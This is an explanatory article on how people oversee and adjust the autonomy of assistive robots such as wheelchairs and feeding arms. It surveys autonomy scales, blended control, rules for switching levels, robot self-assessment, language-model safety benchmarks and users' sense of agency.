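# Human oversight of autonomy levels in assistive robots: recommendations, alerts and the transfer of control

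## What is a level of autonomy in an assistive robot?

An assistive robot helps a person do daily tasks that disability, illness or age makes hard, such as moving about, eating, fetching things or keeping to a routine at home. Its level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a given task it does without a person. Some assistive robots move only while a person steers them, others carry out a whole task after one command, and many can work in several ways between those extremes. Human oversight means that somebody chooses or approves the level of autonomy, watches what the robot does, and can take back control. Oversight is harder than with a factory robot because the person closest to an assistive robot may be unable to step aside, push it away or reach a stop button.

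### The robots and the people around them

The main kinds of assistive robot are robotic wheelchairs, robotic arms and mobile home robots. A robotic wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer between the joystick and the wheels. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of systems that people and robots steer together, includes a robotic wheelchair whose software filters the user's commands to keep the chair within safety limits. An assistive arm can be mounted on a table or a wheelchair. One example is the MICO, a six-jointed arm that appears in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025). Jain and Argall had people fetch and handle objects with it, using a joystick or a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths through a tube into commands. A feeding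 robot is an assistive arm with a fork or spoon at its end.

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a mobile home robot in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, 59, has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and also has dementia. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day a wheeled robot, Hello Robot's Stretch 4, rolls out of the hallway and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

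Brian Marquis is the user, the person the robot assists. Brenda Marquis is a caregiver on site. There may also be a remote operator, who watches through the robot's cameras and can steer it from elsewhere. The caregiver and the remote operator are both supervisors, meaning people other than the user who watch over the robot and can intervene. A remote operator may also oversee other robots. Hagenow and colleagues describe fleets, mostly outside assistive care, in which one person oversees several machines and each machine sends a request for help when its software is uncertain.

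Suppose a robot is feeding dinner to a woman who cannot move her arms. It has speared a piece of potato and is holding the fork a few centimetres from her mouth. She can speak, turn her head and close her lips, so she can refuse the bite, but she cannot push the fork aside. Her caregiver could, but would first have to come in from the next room. A remote operator on call could draw the robot's arm back, but only once connected, and would have to rely on what the camera shows. How much should the robot do by itself in the next few seconds?

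### From one scale to several

The best-known numbered scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, used to search for, recover and handle objects. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table below gives the ten levels in the wording that later authors usually quote, illustrated by the choice of the next bite.

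| Level | What the computer does | The next bite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action | A person picks the food and steers the fork |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every food on the plate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists potato and beans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests potato |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The robot spears the potato after she says yes |
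| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot announces potato and starts after five seconds unless she says no |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot spears the potato, then announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The robot names the food only when she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The software determines whether she hears about it |
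| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | She has no say |

Some steps between levels are larger than others. If she says nothing, the robot withholds the bite at level 5 but delivers it at level 6. For someone who speaks slowly or whose mouth is full, that step probably matters more than any other in the table.

Critics complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose, a use which, the textbook notes, the original report never intended. A different weakness matters more for robots. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the scale deals mainly with output, meaning the choice of an action and its execution. It has little on how the machine gathers information or what it makes of it. (Readers who look up the scale in their report should know that the table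 there prints level 1 twice, which pushes every later number up by one and drops the tenth level.)

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the dinner example, the camera records the plate and the woman's face (acquiring). Software works out where the potato is and whether her mouth is open (analysing). The robot or a person decides that the next bite is potato and that it comes now (deciding), and the arm moves (acting). Each function can be automated to a different degree, so a system has four settings instead of one. The three researchers also proposed a procedure for choosing these settings. The designer picks a setting and checks how it affects people, especially their workload and their situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on. After adjusting the setting, the designer checks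 how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong outcome would be, then adjusts it again. Beer and colleagues find the model useful, but say it defines only the low and high ends for each function and gives designers little guidance on what a medium setting would be.

Their own framework, for service robots in homes and workplaces, reduces the functions to three: sensing, planning and acting. A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it can do these in its surroundings, with little or no outside control, to reach a goal set by a person or by the robot itself. The designer asks what the task is, then which parts of it the robot should perform, and then how far it can perform them. The answer to the first question can change all the rest. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous if the task is to clean a flat floor, but only semi-autonomous if the task includes picking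 things up off the floor and emptying the dust bin. On a staircase it cannot do the job at all. A level of autonomy therefore describes a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular place. The framework then assigns that autonomy to one of ten levels.

| Level in Beer and colleagues' framework | Senses | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual teleoperation | person | person | person |
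| 2. Action support | both | person | both |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | both | person | both |
| 4. Batch processing | both | person | robot |
| 5. Decision support | both | both | robot |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | both | both | robot |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | both | both | robot |
| 8. Supervisory control | both | robot | robot |
| 9. Executive control | robot | robot, after a person may have set the goal | robot |
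| 10. Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries in the three columns, but they differ in who makes the next move. At level 5, the person picks a plan and orders the robot to carry it out. At level 6, the robot keeps working and the person may step in if it has trouble. At level 7, the robot asks for help when it runs into difficulty. The difference between levels 6 and 7 is considerable for a user who cannot easily interrupt the robot, and the columns do not show it. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between levels are blurred and that the levels are approximations.

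A single figure leaves out still more. One measure they suggest divides the number of subtasks the robot completes by the number the goal requires. A bite might have four subtasks: choosing the food, spearing it, carrying it to the mouth, and deciding when it goes in. In one arrangement, the software chooses the food and the moment, while a remote operator steers the fork. In another, the woman chooses the food and the moment, while the robot does all the moving. Both score 50 per cent, but only in the second does she control what she eats and when.

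Measures based on time have a related fault. One common version counts all the time when a person isn't controlling the robot as autonomy, so the percentages for human control and autonomy always add up to 100. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to this zero-sum picture and put human involvement and robot involvement on separate axes. A remotely steered robot and a swarm of drones both need a lot from their human operators, but the drones also pursue goals of their own, while the steered robot does nothing by itself. A percentage split also can't describe the fork hovering in front of the woman's mouth if nobody is steering it and no program is about to move it, because both involvements are then close to zero.

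Kim and colleagues also reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction that use the word "autonomy" or a related word. In 238 of them the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", while 235 stated or implied a definition. This loose usage can make findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy led to more trust in the robot and another in which it led to less. They suggest that both can be right, because the first seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the second by how much thinking the robot appeared to do.

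### Four ways to divide the steering

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly, either nearby or from a distance. The motors follow the joystick, and the person must notice hazards such as the edge of a table.

Automatic stopping adds one exception to this. The person's command goes through unchanged until a sensor detects something too close, and then the software stops the motion regardless of the joystick position. On a feeding arm, a force sensor similarly stops the fork when it meets resistance. Assisted teleoperation, at level 3 of the framework above, goes a little further by steering the robot around the obstacle. In both cases the person still decides where to go.

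Blended control mixes the two sets of commands all the time. A common formula, which Farhadi and colleagues give in slightly different notation, is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − a) · u_person + a · u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, u_person is what the person asks for, u_robot is what the robot's software proposes, and a is the robot's share, a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the person has full control and at a = 1 the robot has it. Some papers use the symbol for the person's share instead, so a value of 0.9 in those papers means that the robot hardly interferes. Comparing numbers from two papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

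Suppose a wheelchair user pushes the joystick straight ahead, which asks for 0.4 metres per second and no turn. The planner, the software that works out a path, proposes 0.2 metres per second with a turn of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second), because there is a door frame ahead. With a = 0.5 the motors receive:

forward speed = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m/s

turning rate = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 rad/s

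The wheelchair follows a course that neither the user nor the planner chose. Speed divided by turning rate gives the radius of the curve, which is 2 metres for the blend and about 0.67 metres for the planner's proposal. If the planner needed the tighter curve to clear the door frame, the wheelchair may hit the frame. Blending can also combine two safe commands into an unsafe one. If the user means to pass a chair on the left and the planner means to pass it on the right, the average of their commands can steer the wheelchair into it.

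Designers can remedy this by keeping automatic stopping underneath the blend. They can also increase a as an obstacle gets closer. At a = 0.9, the same two commands give 0.22 m/s and 0.27 rad/s, a curve with a radius of about 0.8 metres, which is close to the planner's command. Or they can use a different share for each direction of movement, which Bowman and co-workers tried in a study that Hagenow and colleagues cite. With a = 0 for speed and a = 1 for turning, the user controls the speed and the software steers.

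Many systems also give the software a larger share of control as it becomes more confident about what the person is trying to do. It may infer from the arm's path so far that the user is reaching for the cup and not the plate, and then help the arm towards the cup. Farhadi and colleagues write that this help can feel like an extension of the user's own will when the inference is right, but that the user and the software pull against each other when it is wrong. Automatic adjustment also matters for oversight because the division of control can change many times within one reach or one drive, with no button press to mark the change.

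In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. This corresponds to level 8 in the framework of Beer and colleagues, who call it supervisory control and specify that the person monitors continuously. A caregiver in the next room who cannot see the fork is therefore not supervising in this sense. She may begin to supervise when she receives an alert, which is a signal for a person to look, decide or take over. If she then takes the arm, this is a transfer of control, in which control over a task passes from robot to person or from person to robot. Engineers use the term traded control when person and machine routinely take turns in this way.

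Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for settings where direct steering was not feasible. Hagenow and colleagues include assistive applications among these settings, along with links that have long time delays. The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the motion accordingly. "Shared autonomy" followed about twenty years later, also in space robotics. Some authors now use "shared control" only for systems in which a person sets the level of autonomy by hand, and "shared autonomy" for those that adjust it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as interchangeable, and most readers will see them used that way. In the broad sense, shared control is any arrangement in which both the person's and the robot's commands shape the motion. Blending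 is the simplest form, and automatic stopping is a borderline case.

Hagenow and colleagues selected 195 papers on such designs, published from 2020 to 2024 in three general robotics venues. Assistive robotics was the largest field of application, with 49 papers. In 111 of the 195 papers, the main benefit to the person was that the robot refined a coarse or imperfect command. This help matters most when the user can give only a muscle or brain signal, which is usually too crude to complete the task by itself. But 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, which typically means no formal user evaluation, and the median among the larger studies was 10 people. These figures cover all fields, and the survey left out the specialised conferences on human-robot interaction, where larger trials may well have appeared. Even so, they are a reason for caution about any general claim that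 one way of dividing control suits users best.

### What the robot can do, and what it is doing

People often use the word "level" for four different things about a robot's autonomy: the highest level it is capable of, the level recommended, the highest level permitted, and the level it is currently operating at. Drivers easily distinguish the corresponding speeds of a car. A car might be able to reach 200 km/h when the navigation app suggests 90 to save fuel, the speed limit is 110, and the driver is doing 100.

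A robot's capability is what it can do in a given task and place. It corresponds to the car's top speed but varies more, because glare, poor light or a shiny surface can blind a sensor that worked well an hour earlier. Laboratory figures are a poor guide to capability. An assessment of mobile robots in general, which Beer and colleagues cite, found that robots in the field failed about ten times as often as research robots.

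The recommended level is the one that software or a person proposes for the present situation. Like the app's 90, it changes nothing until someone or something acts on it. The authorised level is the highest that the responsible people or rules permit for this robot, task and place, and a good recommendation does not raise it. The same arm may have permission to fetch a cup unattended but none to bring a fork to someone's face. The level in force is the one at which the robot is actually running, whatever a screen displays or a program recommends. A driver can read a car's actual speed off the speedometer, but a robot may have no equally reliable instrument for its level in force, and problems arise when a supervisor mistakes one of the other three levels for it.

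The four can differ when a robot feeds a woman at dinner. The robot can carry a bite all the way into her open mouth. The software recommends doing so now because the camera has a clear view of her face and the last ten bites went well. The people responsible for her care have authorised less: the robot may spear and carry food by itself, but it must wait for her to say yes before moving the last few centimetres. If everything works as it should, the level in force is the authorised one, and the fork stays still until she speaks. She cannot tell from the still fork whether the robot is waiting for her word or has stopped because of a fault, and the caregiver in the next room cannot see the fork at all.

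## How does a robot work out which level to recommend?

Before recommending a change of level, a robot's software has to determine whose part of the work is going badly, which it can't do by measuring danger. The robot should take more control if the problem is the user's steering, and give up control if the problem is its own perception or plan.

A wheelchair's distance from a door frame is not enough to determine whether it needs more autonomy. If the chair is drifting towards the frame because the user's hand trembles and pushes the joystick too far to the left, more autonomy would help, because the planner can hold the chair in the middle of the doorway. But if the software has the chair's position wrong by 20 centimetres, and the planner is steering into the frame while the user pulls the joystick the other way, more autonomy would cause the collision.

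| User's steering | Robot's perception and plan | Sensible recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Either can drive, so the user's preference decides |
| Poor | Good | More autonomy |
| Good | Poor | Less autonomy |
| Poor | Poor | Stop, and bring in a supervisor |

The case in the bottom row is more common with assistive robots than with most others. If the camera on a feeding arm loses sight of the user's mouth, the problem is the robot's perception. But the user cannot steer the fork, so a lower autonomy level leaves nobody in control until a caregiver or a remote operator takes over.

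### A rule with two distances

The simplest automatic rules compare one measurement with a fixed limit. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, put such a rule into a robotic wheelchair with a laser scanner. The chair had three levels: teleoperation by joystick, automatic stopping, and blended control with equal shares for user and planner. The level could change only one step at a time, under two conditions:

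- If the nearest obstacle stays closer than 0.65 metres for more than 3 seconds, autonomy goes up one level.
- If the nearest obstacle stays farther away than 0.75 metres for more than 3 seconds, autonomy goes down one level.

Suppose the user is driving by joystick alone and turns into a passage with a wall half a metre away. Once the distance reading has stayed below 0.65 metres for just over 3 seconds, the chair moves up to automatic stopping and sounds an alert. If the wall stays that close, the rule can raise the level again, to blended control. The level comes back down when the passage widens and the reading stays above 0.75 metres. Someone who brushes past the chair in one second does not change the level.

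Miller and colleagues set the distances and the time by trial and give no reason for the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 metres. Such a gap is standard in control engineering, where it is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it. With a single limit at 0.70 metres, small wobbles could make a chair following a wall at about that distance change level again and again. With two limits, the distance has to change by at least 10 centimetres before a shift can reverse. Between the limits the level stays as it was, so a chair at 0.70 metres can be at different levels depending on its earlier distance. The 3-second condition filters out brief disturbances, but by itself it would not prevent repeated changes if the chair weaved slowly, spending four seconds on each side of a single limit.

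During the 3-second waiting time, a wheelchair moving at 0.4 metres per second, a very slow walking pace, covers 1.2 metres, which is farther than either limit. The rule therefore suits long narrow passages but is useless against an obstacle straight ahead. It also always treats closeness as a reason for more autonomy and cannot lower the level in response to a laser error.

### What predicts a shift

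That study used the rule only as a tool for finding out which signals best predict an upcoming shift. Sixteen people aged 21 to 37, none with a motor impairment, drove the chair around obstacle courses that included a doorway, a ramp, a narrow straight, a tight turn and a moving obstacle. To load their attention, the researchers also had them respond to occasional malfunctions in gauges shown on a tablet on the chair. Participants could ask aloud for more or less help at any time, and an experimenter then changed the level. These requests always overrode the rule.

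The participants and the rule together produced 1,044 shifts, about 11 per drive, but 99.5 per cent of the recorded data contained no shift. A program that always predicted "no shift" would therefore be right 99.5 per cent of the time but useless. The researchers instead scored their programs by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to success in predicting upward shifts, downward shifts and no shift. On this measure, guessing would score 45.9 per cent.

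They compared three sets of signals. The person's own signals were how smoothly and how often the person moved the joystick. They measured disagreement between the person and the planner in two ways, by subtracting the joystick's current command from the planner's and by projecting both commands forward to measure how far the two paths diverge. The largest set also included the distance to the nearest obstacle.

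| Signals | Best score with measures designed by hand | Best score with raw signals and a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Person's commands only | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Disagreement between person and planner | 85.4% | 58.6% |
| Person's commands, disagreement and obstacle distance | 91.9% | 86.0% |

Disagreement between the two streams of commands was far more informative than any measure of the person alone, but only when someone had worked out the comparison by hand. Neural networks given both streams in raw form did no better than those given only the joystick commands.

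Two features of the data make the higher figures less convincing. First, the 1,044 shifts include those that the distance rule made, so a program given the distance to the nearest obstacle can partly relearn the rule. Miller and colleagues suggest this as one reason the neural networks improved so much in the bottom row. Second, the programs learned to predict when shifts happened, not whether they helped anyone.

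Disagreement between the user and the software also doesn't show whether the robot should recommend more autonomy or less. In the doorway, the trembling user and the user resisting a planner's error may disagree with the software by the same amount. The robot needs more evidence to tell whether the user or the software is right.

The study is only suggestive for users with impairments. It shows that when drivers with steady hands are distracted by a tablet, their disagreement with the planner predicts a change of level. A person with a tremor makes jerky joystick movements even when driving well. Someone with a sip-and-puff device gives a few separate commands, which will probably differ from a planner's smooth curve most of the time. A program trained on the sixteen participants might read either pattern as a constant need for help. That would be a serious error because too much assistance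 can reduce a person's independence, as Miller and colleagues point out. A sensible remedy would be to measure each user's normal driving and look for departures from it, but the study did not try this.

### Signals from the face and the heart

Another approach is to estimate how the person feels. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, had people steer two robotic arms by hand to move blocks and test tubes. Software used video of their faces, pulse sensors on their forearms and their arm movements to estimate the probabilities of seven states, four of which (frustrated, stressed, fatigued and sad) counted as adverse. If the combined probability of these four stayed above a limit for one second, and enough time had passed since the last intervention, the robot took over one arm and moved it towards the object, while the person kept control of the other.

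Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. One group steered without help, one received help triggered by geometry, and one received help triggered by their estimated emotional state. Afterwards they watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. Focused or happy states made up 56.7 per cent of the labels without help, 71.4 per cent with the geometric trigger and 79.2 per cent with the emotional trigger. Liang and colleagues report a rise of up to 39.7 per cent, which compares the emotional trigger with no help. The rise over the geometric trigger is about 11 per cent, and adverse states were slightly more common with the emotional trigger than with the geometric one, at 11.0 per cent of labels against 9.0. The group with the emotional trigger also completed the least on the hardest task, placing test tubes in a rack. With ten different people in each group, chance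 could account for differences of this size.

The estimates matched people's own labels in only 25.9 per cent of cases. Some operators looked tense while concentrating well, and others smiled while confused. The method would probably do worse with a user whose face moves little because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease.

Better estimates would not show whether to raise or lower the level of autonomy either. A person may be frustrated because the arm is hard to steer or because the robot keeps taking control of it, and more autonomy makes the second problem worse.

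### Swapping whoever is in control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, used software that measured how well the task was going and, if it was going badly, switched control between the person and the robot. The software did not try to diagnose either of them. The robot was a small wheeled vehicle for disaster response, so the evidence comes from outside assistive care. At one level of autonomy, a person steered it with a joypad, and at the other, it drove itself to a point the person had clicked on a map. Either the operator or the software could change the level at any time, which engineers call mixed initiative.

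The measure of progress was a difference in speed. A planner with an ideal map, free of noise and unexpected obstacles, computed how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracted the robot's real speed and smoothed the result over time:

new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × old average

A switch was due once the average error passed 0.07 metres per second. When the robot stood still, the system counted an error of 0.1 metres per second, the largest it allowed. One such reading raises an average of zero to only 0.006, and it takes 20 in a row to pass 0.07, so a short hesitation alone does not trigger a switch. The researchers chose both numbers by replaying recordings of earlier drives and finding the values that best reproduced the switches the operators had made themselves.

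In a pilot trial, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced the sharp limit with a graded one and prevented switches while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of trouble.

They then ran two experiments. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. Artificial noise in the laser readings made the robot's own driving worse in one part of the maze, and having to compare pictures of rotated objects made the operator's driving worse in another. In the second experiment, 12 people steered a real robot around a university building and looked for hazard signs and victims, which were represented by a toy meerkat and a teddy bear. A box missing from the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

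| Who could change the level | Mean time | Workload score | Switches per drive | Switches by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation:** operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | none |
| Simulation: operator or software | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulation: software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| **Real robot:** nobody, joypad throughout | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none | none |
| Real robot: operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | none |
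| Real robot: operator or software | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

The software appeared to help in the simulation, where drives were faster and felt easier than when the operator alone chose the level. But the same people had done the operator-only drives seven months earlier, and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the gain. The set-up also favoured a simple swap of control. Problems affected either the robot's laser or the operator, never both at once, so either the operator or the robot was always fit to take over.

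With the real robot, the advantage disappeared. Operators who chose the level themselves were clearly faster than those who had only the joypad. When the software could also switch levels, the mean time was between the other two and did not differ reliably from either. The number of switches rose from 9 to 15, although the software made only three or four of them.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict for control between the operator and the software. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, although their stated goal was the middle of the room. Others were squeezing past the box. The software detected poor progress towards the goal and switched to autonomous driving, then the operator switched back to finish the manoeuvre, and this cycle could repeat. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after every switch before making another, but the conflict lasted longer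 than that. Participants said some switches made sense and others felt intrusive. Drives with more switches by the software also took longer, perhaps because the switches caused delay or because weaker drivers triggered more of them.

Wheelchair users often change goals along the way. A user heading for the kitchen might stop to greet a neighbour, or turn towards the window to see who has arrived. Software that measures only progress towards the kitchen cannot distinguish either act from being stuck. Chiou and colleagues propose that the software predict what the operator is trying to do, so that a new goal does not count as a failure to reach the old one.

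Their swap also depends on the party receiving control being able to fix the problem, which is often not the case in assistive care. An operator with a joypad usually can, but the woman at dinner can't take the fork, however badly the robot is doing.

### Predicting the robot's own success

The methods so far judge the person, or the person and robot together. A robot can also estimate its chance of succeeding alone, which matters in deciding whether it should give up control. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the software ran 100 simulated drives before each task and summarized the results for the operator in a short statement, such as that the robot had good confidence in reaching the goal. But an estimate made before the task becomes outdated if the surroundings change, for example when somebody leaves a chair in the hallway.

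Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) studied this problem in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, using a wheeled robot in a laboratory, again outside assistive care. Their software ran a detailed simulation of the robot's task ten times, starting from its current position and including all known obstacles. It then compared the results with a target, such as arriving within 60 seconds.

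The comparison depends on both how many results meet the target and how far each result is from it. Suppose eight of the ten simulated drives finish 10 seconds early and two finish 20 seconds late. Leaving out a small constant in the published formula, the early drives contribute 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the late drives 0.2 × 20 = 4, a favourable ratio of two to one. If the two late drives were 60 seconds late, they would contribute 12 and the ratio would be unfavourable, although the same number of drives met the target. The software converts the ratio into a score between 0 and 1, and the score into one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

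One round of these simulations took 46 seconds on average, too long to repeat constantly, so a check that took 0.003 seconds decided when a new round was worthwhile. Every second, the software compared the robot's real position with the positions that the simulations had predicted for that moment, and calculated the probability of a result at least as unusual. This probability is near 1 when the robot is moving as predicted and falls towards 0 as its position becomes more surprising. For example, if the simulations put the robot 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of half a metre, but it has covered only 2 metres, the probability is about 0.046. That is below the limit of 0.05 that the researchers chose for their demonstration, so it triggers a new round of simulations.

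The check responded as intended on the real robot. Its average value was 0.91 when the simulation included the sandbags on the route, 0.60 when the sandbags were unexpected, and 0.26 when a cardboard box blocked the way. A higher limit made predictions more accurate because the robot updated them more often, but it also used more computing time.

In ten demonstration runs, somebody placed a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, the check detected that it was no longer moving as predicted, and after new simulations the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over, steered around the box and handed control back. After another round of simulations, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. Here a person decided what to do with the recommendation, whereas in the wheelchair and the disaster robot the recommended level took effect immediately.

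That is a proof of concept. The supervisor was the first author, who knew exactly what the labels meant. The researchers had deliberately left the robot unable to steer around obstacles, and the box carried a printed marker that the robot's camera could recognise. 46 seconds is also a long wait for a person stuck in a doorway. A simpler simulation would be quicker but less accurate.

What a robot monitors matters even more in assistive care. This robot checked only its own position. A feeding arm that did the same would detect nothing unexpected if the woman turned her head away while the fork followed its planned path exactly. The arm's designers would have to include her face and mouth among the things the software predicts.

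A robot's self-assessment can also be wrong, and a faulty sensor may affect both the robot's performance and its estimate of that performance. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, estimate the chance of success by monitoring whether the assumptions behind the robot's design still hold. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added an estimate of the probability that the original estimate is correct. If that probability is low, the robot has reason to recommend less autonomy even when its predicted chance of success is high.

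### Can a language or vision model decide?

All these methods depend on quantities that an engineer picked in advance. A large model trained on text, images and video might instead take the whole situation into account, including a cup that is too full or a child who has come into the kitchen. Researchers in assistive robotics have already used language models for a narrower task. A two-axis joystick cannot move every joint of an arm at once, so the user has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the hand to turning the wrist. LAMS, a 2025 system by Tao, Yang, Ding and Erickson that Liang and colleagues cite, uses a language model and the task context to switch modes automatically, while the user still steers.

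Recommending a level is harder, because the model must judge what this particular robot can safely do. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested related abilities in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. It includes 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The largest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, correctly named the likely type of injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were less reliable at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, with a best score of 74 per cent.

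The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, with accuracy on 287 short generated clips falling by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, during which a wheelchair moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 30 centimetres.

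The test most relevant to choosing a level measured whether models respect the limits of a robot's body. A model received a picture and a rule, such as that the robot can lift no more than 10 kilograms with one arm, and had to point to objects the robot could handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counted as a violation. Across 164 pairs of rule and picture, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, with the most errors on what a given gripper can hold. A model that misjudges the gripper will tend to recommend autonomy for a task the robot can't do.

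Pointing at objects in generated pictures is quite different from recommending a level in a real kitchen. The results could also improve quickly. Jindal and colleagues found that models did better with more computing time before they answered, and that extra training on such rules produced versions that beat all the large models they had tested. But more computing time is a problem for a robot that must react at once, and the smaller, faster models that could run on the robot itself generally scored lower.

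In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 along with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for a person when it is uncertain. A model that did all this well would have much of what it needs to recommend a level. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims large gains in following safety instructions and in behaviour near people, and says the model can now detect spills and slips from live video. Humanoid.guide notes that the release contains no independent test results. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes earlier models, Google DeepMind says that stopping when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

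For now, it is safer to let such a model recommend less autonomy freely, but more autonomy only within limits that separate software enforces. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, adds that what a particular robot may do at a particular site still depends on its authorised level, even if the model has a good benchmark score.

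## How much autonomy do users and caregivers want the robot to have?

People may not always want the level of autonomy that gets the task done best, although most methods for recommending a level assume they do. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) cites two earlier results that suggest this. In a three-week study published by D.-J. Kim and co-workers in 2012, people with spinal cord injuries compared steering an assistive arm by hand with leaving the work to the arm. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but the average satisfaction score at the end was higher for manual steering. Later, Gopinath, Jain and Argall let people customise how a robot combined its commands with theirs. People chose settings that performed worse than the best one available, even after trying it.

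### The sense of agency

A likely reason is the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. Someone who steers a robot's fork to a piece of potato has this feeling, but may not have it when the robot moves the fork by itself. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links a greater sense of control with better physical health and well-being in older adults. This link suggests that control matters for more than comfort, though it does not prove that a robot that takes over will harm anyone.

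Researchers measure the sense of agency explicitly, with questionnaires about how people judge their own control, or implicitly. The best-known implicit measure uses an effect called intentional binding. A person presses a button, something moves after a short delay, and the person estimates the delay. People tend to give shorter estimates when they caused the movement themselves. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have recently questioned whether implicit measures predict how people get on with a device. They used a questionnaire, as did Collier and colleagues.

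According to the comparator model, a leading theory, people compare the outcome they expected from an action with the one they got, and their sense of agency drops if they notice a mismatch. This would explain why a robot's help can lower the sense of agency but sometimes raises it. A driver whose car brakes a little more smoothly than expected may feel like a good driver. Collier and colleagues cite several studies, most outside robotics, in which more automation left the sense of agency intact or improved it.

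### A dial for the amount of help

Collier and colleagues recruited 24 people through a research centre at their university, more than half of them aged 18 to 24. Participants steered a seven-jointed robot arm with a joystick while software blended in its own commands. The robot's share of control ranged from 0 to 1, as in the formula for blended control above, but applied only to the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, so participants could stop the arm by letting go even when the robot's share was 1, which isn't possible with every autonomous robot.

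The first part of the study tested whether people can tell levels apart. Participants grasped a small can twice, without knowing the robot's share either time, and then said which grasp had come with more help or whether the two were equal. They did this five times, with the robot's share differing by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in random order. At a difference of 0.1, most people called the two grasps equal. At 0.2 and above, more people answered correctly than not. On average they got three of the five rounds right, so some of them missed even the larger differences.

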